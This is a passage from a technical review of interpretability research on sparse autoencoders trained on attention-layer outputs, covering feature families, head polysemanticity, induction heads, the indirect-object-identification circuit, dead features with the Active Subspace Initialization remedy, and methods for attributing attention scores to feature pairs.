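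The Gemma-2B layer needed 90 active features to recover 75% of the loss, so the result is weaker on every measure than in most of GPT-2 Small. It's hard to say how much of this is due to model size, because the SAE had 16,384 features, fewer than the GPT-2 Small SAEs had, and Kissane and colleagues used a different training recipe for it. They also rated only one of the model's 18 layers.

### Three families of features

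Kissane and colleagues found three kinds of feature in every model they studied, and all three bring information forward from earlier in the text.

Induction features predict that a sequence will repeat. If "black" was followed by "board" earlier in a text, an induction feature is active at the next "black" and makes "board" more likely. Different induction features predict different tokens, and Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of these features in GELU-2L. They knew of no induction features from MLP SAEs and suspected that they are unique to attention.

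Local context features are active over a short stretch of text with a clear end. One such feature in GELU-2L is active in questions that start with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. "Which" tokens account for over half the variance in its direct feature attribution by source, and for over 95% when the feature's value is above 2. Three heads each account for more than a tenth of the variance in its attribution by head, so this feature would be hard to find by studying heads one at a time.

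High-level context features can stay active for nearly a whole text. A feature for texts about pets draws on earlier words such as "dog" and "canine" and raises the probability of more such words. Kissane and colleagues point out that a single head can easily compute this feature by attending to earlier pet words and copying them.

In GPT-2 Small they also found features they hadn't seen in the two-layer model. Some continue a series, for instance by predicting "17" after "16". Some predict a name that occurred earlier, and others make an earlier word less likely to be repeated. A feature in layer 9 predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half". This surprised them because it seems to require checking that the current word is "and" and the previous one is a number, which they would have expected an MLP to do.

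### Testing the "board" feature

Kissane and colleagues examined the "board" feature of GELU-2L much more closely than they needed to for their ratings. They wrote a simple rule that marks a token if an earlier copy of it was followed by "board", then checked whether the feature activates on the tokens the rule marks, and vice versa.

The first comparison tests specificity, meaning whether the feature is active only where the rule applies. Strong activations matched the rule well, but many weak ones didn't. Some mismatches were looser repetitions that the rule didn't cover. Kissane and colleagues suggest that others come from interference between features, or from true features that the SAE had no room for and represented by combining several learned ones.

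The second comparison tests sensitivity, or whether the feature is active wherever the rule applies. In a million tokens, the feature was inactive at 68 places where the rule applied. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction there, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token. That is plausible, but they made this judgement after seeing the cases.

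They also tested two rival explanations. If the feature signalled any repetition, it should have been active throughout a random sequence that repeats, but it was active only where "board" came next. If it signalled any confident prediction of "board", it should have been active after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it wasn't. It became active when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the text.

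The feature also affects the model's predictions in the expected way. When Kissane and colleagues removed it over 10 million tokens, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from positions where the next token was "board". Almost all of the feature's activity comes from head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1), which accounts for 94% of the variance in its attribution by head.

To see whether "board" was typical, they selected the 586 features (about 5% of the live features) in which head 1.6 has a share of at least 0.6. They tested each feature on 200 texts containing the token it boosts most. A feature passed if it was active before repeated occurrences of the token more than 60% of the time and was not active before the first. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that depend little on the head. If attention layers have several families with one feature per token, a complete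 SAE would have to be extremely wide.

Friedman and colleagues show on GPT-2 Small that reading only the texts in which a feature is most active can mislead. Of the texts containing the pair of tokens that typically activates a feature, 5% to 25% also contained a distracting token, such as "twitter" for the web-address feature, and the feature was weaker in these texts on average. Adding more copies of the distracting token weakened it further. Such texts rarely appear among the strongest examples, so a reader who sees only those examples will describe the feature too broadly. Another first-layer feature grows stronger as "games" occurs more often, so a reader could easily mistake it for a feature about games.

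### How many jobs does a head do?

Kissane and colleagues next looked at all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, examining the ten features to which each head contributed the largest share. In the first layers, these features were mostly about single words and word pairs. In the middle layers they were more abstract, with one head in layer 8 devoted to constructions like "either A or B", and in the last layer they were mostly about grammar. For several heads whose function was already known from other methods, the features matched that function. For example, eight of the ten features of head 3.0, known for detecting repeated tokens, were about repeated tokens.

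For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130, or about 90%, seemed to do at least two different things. This is the source of the often-quoted estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* cites the work as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of heads. That is a different claim, because a head with two clear roles still counts as polysemantic.

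The figure depends on how strictly "single-purpose" is defined. Eight of the 130 heads had only one or two features that didn't fit with the rest, and counting those heads as single-purpose lowers the estimate to 85%. The figure also depends on which features the annotator considers related. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text, but the annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics have nothing to do with each other. It could equally be described as a general context head.

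Kissane and colleagues regard 90% as a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads, because ten features are too few to rule out that a head has other roles. But the estimate could also be too high. They acknowledge that an SAE may learn a misleading feature, and one such feature can be enough to make a head look polysemantic.

They checked one head without using an SAE. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and that it completes web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote a set of test texts for each task, removed each head in layer 10 in turn and measured the loss. Removing 10.2 increased the loss most on both tasks. This confirms that both are real uses of the head. For the other 129 heads, the claim still depends on one annotator's grouping of features.

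Such a case turned out differently in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's heads using a crosscoder instead of attention-output SAEs. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for several layers together. An early head known for measuring the width of a line of text also had two other jobs, connecting the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and connecting the pieces of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into a separate cluster for each job. But the features didn't fully explain how the head handles years. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't seen in the attention patterns or the features.

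Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seemed to copy whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the answer to a question or the next speaker in a dialogue. Its activity formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single job but aren't sure, partly because they lack a description precise enough to test. Each type of text involves entirely different features, so someone who read only the head's top features might well have concluded that it had several jobs, much as with head 5.10.

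### Two induction heads that differ

Language models tend to have more induction heads than they seem to need. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. When Kissane and colleagues compared the top ten features of each, those of 5.1 stood out because they were active only after at least two matching tokens. In a text of the form "A B C … A B", such a feature predicts C because both A and B match. The researchers guessed that 5.1 specialises in these long prefixes and that 5.5 needs only one matching token.

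They tested this with the induction score, which is the average attention a head pays to the token that induction would predict. On repeated random sequences, head 5.5 scored 0.7 with just one matching token, while head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 with one and over 0.7 with longer matches. They then took long matches from real training text and replaced an A with a random token, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

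Two further checks supported this finding. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct prediction jumps once the match is longer than one token, while head 5.5's stays about the same. In a random sample of ordinary text, 5.1 mostly attends to tokens after long matches and 5.5 to tokens after short ones.

The experimental results don't depend on the SAE, although the idea came from a person noticing a pattern in two lists of ten features. The experiments also measure the difference between the heads and show that it is one of degree, since head 5.5's score also rises with longer matches. But this explains only one pair of heads. An earlier study of a two-layer model without MLPs found long-prefix induction in both of the model's induction heads, so this division of labour isn't universal.

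Apparent redundancy can also arise because heads share a function. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes small replacement heads for Pythia-160M, one of which performs induction only for the word "you". This head corresponds almost equally to two of the model's original induction heads. About a quarter of the replacement heads are similarly spread across several original heads.

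Luger and colleagues add that induction in Claude Haiku 3.5 often doesn't need matching tokens. In a poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The features involved represent the vowel sound at the end of the line, and the head then predicts a line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". Induction heads can therefore differ in several ways besides prefix length, and a test with repeated random tokens would miss those other differences.

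### The word "and" in indirect object identification

The third investigation concerns indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks in interpretability. The model has to complete both of these sentences with "Mary":

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to

The first follows the ABBA template, in which the name to be predicted comes first, and the second follows the BABA template. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 Small predicts the name. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name is a repeat. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it leads a last group to attend to "Mary" and copy the name. Part of what they carry is a "positional signal" about the first "John", but the researchers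 couldn't work out exactly what that signal consisted of.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains induction heads. They removed one feature at a time from the attention output at the second "John" and recorded the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus that of "John". The model turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Hundreds of features were active at this position in at least one sentence, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the SAE's error had little effect by comparison.

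All three features were active on repeated words whose earlier copy stood next to "and". Two were active when the earlier copy came before "and", and these mattered in BABA sentences. The third was active when the earlier copy came after "and", and it mattered in ABBA sentences. Kissane and colleagues found similar features in layers 3 and 6. They concluded that the signal indicates whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

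In the standard sentences, this is hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that the signal is the subject's position, first or second, because the name before "and" always comes first. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still describes the signal that way. To separate the two ideas, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences, without using the SAE.

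In one experiment, the altered sentences had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but that name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 100% is the normal difference and 0% is the difference when these outputs are set to zero. In another experiment, the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and the model kept just 43%. A signal that meant only "first name" or "second name" should have survived that change.

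"Alongside" was a fair choice. Across the six replacements that Kissane and colleagues tried, the model kept between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"), with an average of about 42%. The wide range suggests that a word close to "and" in meaning or use can partly replace it as the signal. It is also consistent with the order of the names playing some part. Of the three investigations, the features contributed most to this one, because they pointed to a specific word that earlier work on the same heads had overlooked. People still had to read the three features to see what they had in common.

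Different features matter in ABBA and BABA sentences, which suggests that the model solves them in slightly different ways. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found the same split without SAEs. For each sentence, their method traces each attention weight back to the earlier components that caused it. In GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes of wording. The account of GPT-2 Small may therefore not apply even to a model of similar size.

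Kissane and colleagues could not follow the whole circuit through their features. When they replaced a layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model did the task about as well as before for layers 1 to 6 but not for the others. In layer 0 the logit difference dropped noticeably, even though that SAE recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text. In the last layers the logit difference rose, but other predictions changed so much that the reconstruction was probably breaking something. They suspect the late layers need a separate feature for each name, and many names are too rare for the SAE to have learned.

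### Tasks in larger models

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied a harder behaviour in the Gemma-2B model in the table. Given a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model must infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites. The researchers trained SAEs on attention outputs and the residual stream, and transcoders on the MLPs, then estimated how much each feature affects the answer.

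Two groups of features stood out. Task-detection features are active on tokens that complete an example, such as "cold", and 97% of their activity in these prompts is on such tokens. Task-execution features are active just before an answer is due, with 90% of their activity on the arrows. In ordinary text, the execution feature for opposites is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Adding one of these features to the model's activations usually improved its performance on one task, or on a few similar ones such as translations, even when the prompt contained no examples.

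Detection features and execution features are connected through attention-output features and transcoder features. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this connection by removing the detection features while holding all attention patterns fixed. For most tasks, the matching execution features became much weaker. Since the two groups are active at different tokens, this effect has to pass through what the heads copy. Two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form, showed only a weak link, which Kharlapenko and colleagues do not explain.

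The resulting circuits are much larger than the handful of features in the IOI study. Keeping 500 features (counting a feature separately for each type of token) preserved about 60% of the model's performance on average, and doing comparable damage required removing several hundred. The search covered only the later layers, because estimates of each feature's effect were poor in the earlier ones. Attention-output features remain useful in a model this size, but each is one step among many, and there are too many for a person to examine them all closely.

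For Llama 3.1 8B, the best evidence comes from the small replacement heads in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Some attend to a topic word, such as one to do with the presidency, from every later token in the sentence, much like the pets feature. Others do arithmetic. For "36+62=", three small heads carry the first number to the equals sign. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, and someone who read only the top examples for one of these heads would not recognise it as representing 36.

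## Why do so many features trained on attention outputs never activate?

Kissane and colleagues rated only live features, but an attention SAE can also have many dead ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, their early report on a two-layer model, 24% of the first 50 features they looked at were dead. The problem gets much worse at scale, with 87% of features dead in a million-feature SAE trained in the ordinary way on an attention output of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, the first version of their paper on dimensional collapse, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) propose that so many features die because attention outputs after $W_O$ vary mostly within part of the space available to them, whereas an SAE's features start out pointing in every direction.

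### Effective rank

To measure how much of the space a set of activations occupies, Wang and colleagues subtract the mean and compute the singular values. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

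$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If the activations vary equally in $d$ directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is $d$. In two dimensions with singular values 3 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.562, and the effective rank is about 1.75.

This measure gives weak directions a lot of weight. If two of 768 directions each hold 45% of the variance and the other 766 share the rest equally, the effective rank is still about 514. When it is calculated from variances instead of standard deviations, as in some other papers, it is about 5. An effective rank of 60% of the dimensions therefore doesn't mean that the other 40% are empty, and figures based on different formulas aren't comparable.

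Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They studied GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and several Pythia and Qwen3 models, on English web text, code, scientific papers and Chinese text. They also replaced activations with their projection onto the directions in which they vary most, and measured the model's loss. For attention outputs, 39.1% of the directions were enough to recover 99% of the loss, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

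The loss measurement matters because variance can be a poor guide to what a model uses. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that the 64 most variable directions of GPT-2's residual stream hold about 99% of the variance, but keeping only those directions raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) to 524. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were guessing among 524 equally likely tokens.

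The attention output usually has a lower effective rank than the residual stream, but there are exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has an effective rank of 990, and the attention output has 1,122. In Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has 2,000 and the attention output has 2,410. The MLP output has a higher effective rank than the attention output in both cases.

### Overlap between heads

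$W_O$ compresses the attention output by stretching some directions more than others. This mainly affects the directions in which the output varies least. The output's variance in its highest-variance directions closely follows the variance supplied by the heads.

Each head of Llama 3.1 8B has 128 coordinates, so the 32 heads of a layer could together fill all 4,096 dimensions if each wrote to its own directions. But their directions can overlap. For example, suppose two independent heads each write along a single direction with variance 1, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Before $W_O$, the heads have separate coordinates and the effective rank is 2. After $W_O$, the variance is 1.8 along the direction midway between the two and 0.2 at right angles to it. The singular values are then in a 3 to 1 ratio, which gives an effective rank of 1.75.

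Wang and colleagues emphasise the uneven stretching by $W_O$ in the first version of the paper, while in the abstract of the 2026 conference version they attribute the low rank to overlap between heads. These are the same thing in the example. In a real layer, $W_O$ can also stretch unevenly because some heads write more strongly than others, so uneven stretching alone doesn't prove overlap.

There is little outside support for this part of the explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the heads in one layer and finds that they write to slightly less distinct subspaces than they read from, but describes the effect as very weak. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low-dimensional attention activations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. However, it measures queries, keys and values, which all come before $W_O$.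 It also uses stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared, which a single dominant direction can make small. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give a stable rank of only 1.11.

### How a feature dies

Suppose activations vary only in the first two of three coordinates, and a TopK SAE has a feature pointing along the third. That feature's score is the same on every token (zero if there is no offset), so other features always score higher. A feature that is never among the top $K$ adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. A feature along (0.6, 0, 0.8) is only partly outside the plane the activations occupy, but it still scores lower than one along (1, 0, 0) whenever the first coordinate is positive.

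If the occupied part has 60% of the 4,096 dimensions, nearly every random direction has between 57% and 63% of its squared length inside it. The features therefore start with about the same handicap, so something in training must separate them. A plausible account is that the features that activate early turn towards the occupied directions and score higher, while those that don't activate get no gradient and stay where they are. Wang and colleagues name optimisation and competition between features as possible causes but consider the mechanism unresolved.

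The table shows the share of dead features at three levels of sparsity. The SAEs have 32,768 features each and were trained at two sites in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Layer and site | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
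| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The attention output always has far more dead features than the residual stream of the same layer. Wang and colleagues found the same relationship between effective rank and dead features in Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for every layer of the model. But effective rank can't fully explain the dead features. The three residual streams have almost the same rank, yet their share of dead features at an L0 of 32 ranges from 0.3% to 45.7%. The attention output of layer 23 also has a higher rank than that of layer 15, yet it has more dead features at the two higher L0 values.

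Sparsity also has a large effect, and not only on attention outputs. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to text embeddings, 29% of the features for one embedding model were dead when 64 were active at a time, and 4% when 256 were. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also found more dead features at low L0 in artificial data. Those features did activate occasionally, but too rarely for the window used to count them, so the number of dead features depends partly on the length of that window.

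### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), changes only the starting weights of the SAE:

1. Collect attention outputs from the model and subtract their mean.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions, sorted by how much the outputs vary along them.
3. Keep the top directions. Wang and colleagues use 768 of 4,096, and report that anything from 256 to 2,048 works acceptably.
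4. Draw random decoder directions as usual and project them onto the space spanned by the directions kept, which removes everything outside it.
5. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and train normally.

In the three-dimensional example, the projection turns (0.6, 0, 0.8) into (0.6, 0, 0). Once training starts, nothing keeps the features inside the chosen subspace. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave almost identical effective ranks, so the decomposition needs relatively little data.

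The next table compares ASI with standard TopK training and with the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which trains dead features on the remaining error. Each cell gives the number of dead features out of 32,768, followed by the normalised reconstruction error.

| Model and layer | Standard | Auxiliary loss | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 7 | 25,836; 0.329 | 98; 0.298 | 5,308; 0.289 |
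| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 16,144; 0.334 | 55; 0.322 | 4; 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 15,542; 0.213 | 332; 0.202 | 27; 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 19,048; 0.312 | 4; 0.288 | 7; 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 16,286; 0.301 | 66; 0.281 | 566; 0.281 |

ASI reconstructs slightly better than the auxiliary loss in every row (in the last one, the difference is too small to show after rounding), but it doesn't always leave fewer dead features. In layer 7 of Llama, it leaves over 5,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that 768 directions may be a poor fit for that layer's lower effective rank. They also applied a version of ASI to low-rank sparse attention, which replaces an attention layer with many small heads, and again got far fewer dead units.

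At a million features, ASI alone leaves more dead features than the auxiliary loss, though its reconstructions are still better. ASI's best-known result, a drop in dead features from 87% to below 1%, also requires replacing the usual optimiser, Adam, with SparseAdam. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients. These averages become outdated while a feature is inactive, and if the feature then activates, the resulting update can be so large that it permanently deactivates the feature. SparseAdam updates the averages and weights only where the gradient is nonzero.

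### Is low rank the cause?

The correlation between rank and dead features could have other explanations, since attention outputs differ from the residual stream in many ways. The experiments with ASI are stronger evidence that low rank contributes to dead features. When Wang and colleagues initialised the features in a random subspace, every measure got worse, so restricting the starting directions helps only if the directions are right. ASI also made little difference on the residual stream, where the effective rank is high.

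These experiments change how the features are initialised but leave the rank of the activations the same. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the activations themselves. In one layer of Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of the 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance. Even after they subtracted the mean, 73% of an untrained SAE's features never ranked in the top $K$. That share fell steadily to zero as they made the variances more equal.

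This shows that low rank can kill features, but Evo1 is an extreme case. Simon and colleagues saw many such deaths only where the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimensions. They calculate effective rank from variances, which would give a figure lower than 60% for attention outputs, but probably not as low as 2%. Features on attention outputs are therefore more likely to die during training than to start out dead. ASI's failures also suggest this, since it hardly helps when training begins with many active features and gradually reduces the number. Wang and colleagues observed that features drift out of the active subspace during the early phase of such training.

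Simon and colleagues mainly study a different cause of death, a large mean. A feature's score before any biases splits into a constant part and a part that depends on the token:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the feature's score on every input and keeps the feature on, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10 and keeps it off. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the mean relative to the variation predicted the share of dead features at the start of training, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two ways features can die. Starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations removes the problem without adding any ongoing computation.

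Their analysis covers the residual stream, where SAEs could be trained without dead features on all the language models they tested. It is still unknown whether a large mean contributes to dead features on attention outputs. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean before calculating the effective rank but start the SAE's biases at zero, so a large mean could cause dead features without affecting the measured rank. ASI might reduce this effect, because the projection removes any overlap between a feature and the part of the mean outside the chosen subspace.

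Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, is a more drastic remedy. It eliminated dead features at initialisation in the models that Simon and colleagues tested. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports that it also raised the accuracy with which a single feature predicts a known property of the text from 0.754 to 0.809, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Whitening also changes how reconstruction errors are weighted. On attention outputs, errors in directions that $W_O$ nearly suppresses would count as much as errors in the strongest directions.

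### Are more live features better features?

For layer 15 of Llama, ASI nearly doubles the number of live features, from about 16,600 to almost all 32,768, but reduces the reconstruction error by only 5%. Many of the additional features probably refine or duplicate what the others represented. Features revived by the auxiliary loss seem to contribute even less, since SAEs trained with it reconstruct worse than SAEs trained with ASI that have the same number of live features.

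Wang and colleagues also rated 50 features from an SAE with ASI and 50 from an SAE without it, not knowing which SAE each feature came from. They saw a clear pattern with at most two exceptions in 31 of the features with ASI and 30 of those without. If that holds for the whole dictionary, ASI yields more interpretable features in total, but the average feature is no easier to interpret. With samples this small, though, they could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

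ASI leaves out the weakest directions at the start, but the reconstruction error along them is nearly the same with ASI (0.0033) as without it (0.0035). In both SAEs, almost no live feature points mainly along these directions. Either they hold no features of their own or their signals are too weak for an SAE to learn.

Preventing dead features has brought clearer gains in other kinds of model. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a closely matching feature. An SAE with 2,048 features and a bias initialised at the centre of the activations matched 100 concepts, while an ordinary SAE with 8,192 features matched 73. Centring changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia, whose activations have relatively small means and whose SAEs already had few dead features.

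## Can features explain where an attention head looks?

Even a full set of live, interpretable features on an attention output would describe only the information the heads moved. The attention pattern determines which tokens that information came from, and direct feature attribution takes the pattern as given. The method Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders and traces a prediction back through their features, also takes the pattern as given.

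Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show what this leaves out. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Tracing the prediction back leads directly to features for "Sally" at the earlier "Sally" token. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that token and not to "visiting". They might have attended to whatever followed the last "Aunt", to any name, or to the name of an aunt. Here all three rules lead to the same token and the same output feature. If the text also mentioned a neighbour called Tom, heads that attend to any name could attend to "Tom" too, while the other two rules would still select only "Sally".

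### Splitting a score into feature pairs

A head's score for a source token, the dot product of query and key, is $a_t^\top M a_s$ with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Suppose an SAE writes each vector as $a = \hat a + e$, where $e$ is the error and $\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i$. Multiplying out gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_t^\top M a_s ={}& \sum_{i,j} f_i(a_t)\, f_j(a_s)\; d_i^\top M d_j \\
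&+ \sum_i f_i(a_t)\, d_i^\top M b + \sum_j f_j(a_s)\, b^\top M d_j + b^\top M b \\
&+ e_t^\top M \hat a_s + \hat a_t^\top M e_s + e_t^\top M e_s .
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line has one term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side feature. The middle line contains the SAE's constant $b$, and the bottom line contains the errors. (For an SAE on the residual stream, one first has to hold the normalisation factor fixed, as in recursive attribution.) Here is an invented case for the second "Aunt" as query and "Sally" as key:

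| | "first name" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | Constant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Constant | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The score is 6.0. The two feature pairs contribute 4.0, and terms involving a reconstruction error contribute 0.8. Errors matter more here than in a single reconstruction because both the query and the key have them. If features captured 90% of the query and 90% of the key, their pairs would account for only 81% of the score.

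Real cases have far more terms. Two dictionaries of 24,576 features form 604 million possible pairs for each head. If 50 features are active on each token, a single attention score has 2,500 terms, one for each pair of active features. A text of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of tokens, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small would produce about 1.8 billion terms.

Sorting the terms by size helps only partly, because the softmax depends on the differences between tokens' scores. If a query feature adds 5 to every token's score, it may be the largest term in each score and still have no effect on the attention pattern. And once one token's score is much higher than the rest, changes in the other scores have little effect. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 give the first token more than 99.9% of the attention, and so do scores of 10, 3 and −4.

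*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the pair scores directly from the weights and applies a softmax across the whole dictionary, as though each feature were a token. This identifies features that would attend mostly to a few others, and features that would receive a lot of attention. The method requires no text, but a real token has many features at once, and the softmax in a real attention head covers only tokens in the same text.

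### Bilinear query-key dictionaries

Bilinear query-key dictionaries, a method from 2024, use the attention pattern as the training target. Two sparse encoders read the normalised residual stream. One encoder's features predict the queries for all heads in a layer, and the other's predict the keys. Training compares the resulting attention pattern with the real one using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The features therefore don't have to capture differences in queries and keys that don't affect the pattern.

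A further training step selects the pairs of query and key features. It learns a mask over a table with an entry for every combination of query feature, key feature and head. A sparsity penalty pushes the mask towards zero for entries that aren't needed to preserve the attention pattern.

In tests on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, the query and key sides each had 2,400 features, and the table for a layer had 69 million entries. The mask removed over 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. On average, only 14 to 20 features were active on each side. Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model recovered almost all of the loss, although this is a fairly easy test because removing the patterns harms the model less than removing other components does. In an informal comparison, dictionaries that had to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves needed about 16,000 features to give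 similarly accurate patterns.

Explaining where a head looks may not explain what it does with the information there. In layer 10, the same feature pair was the most active for heads 10.0 and 10.7 when they attended to names, but 10.0 copies the name, while 10.7 makes it less likely.

Between 80% and 95% of the features died in training, and many of the surviving features and pairs made no sense to a human reader. The table also grows with the square of the dictionary size. With 24,576 features on each side, a single layer would start with 7.2 billion entries.

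### Singular vectors

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, don't train anything. They apply a singular value decomposition to each head's matrix $M$, extended to include the biases of the queries and keys. This splits the score into

$$a_t^\top M a_s = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot a_t)(v_k \cdot a_s),$$

where the directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the directions $v_k$. Each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction. In GPT-2 Small the sum has 64 terms, and there is no error.

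Franco and Crovella find the terms that matter for a given pair of tokens by discarding the largest possible set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 1, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four cancel out and the head's score of 9 comes from the first two. When a head gave more than half its attention to one token, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three.

The rule itself keeps this number low, since negative terms cancel many of the positive ones. The same terms recur across 256 IOI sentences, which is stronger evidence for the method. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly uses a single term. Head 8.6, which passes on information about the repeated name, consistently uses about six. Head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense for a head that detects repeated tokens and has to compare them in full. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align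 with Features* (2026) adds a control from a toy model, in which the split was sparse only if at least one relevant pair of features was present. In Pythia's IOI heads, the split generally became sparser during training.

Franco and Crovella then traced the IOI circuit backwards from the heads that copy the name, looking for earlier heads that write along the selected directions. When they kept only the most frequent links, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the circuit already known from other methods, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit. The extra heads may also contribute to the task, since removing the signal on a single link nearly always made the model worse at it and strengthening the signal made the model better. These edits typically changed the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1%.

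The trace leaves out MLPs and any attention to the first token. The singular directions also needn't be individually interpretable. Each head has at most 64, all at right angles to each other, so a head that responds to more than 64 properties has to represent some of them as combinations of directions. Franco and Crovella found that the signal read by head 9.9 separates names from other words, but they left a wider study of the signals' meanings to future work.

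A follow-up by Franco and Crovella (2025), *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looks for low-dimensional features that components write into tokens and heads then read. It uses relative attention, a linear measure of how much higher a head scores one token than the average of the others. This measure cancels anything that raises all the scores equally, which removes one of the problems with sorting raw terms.

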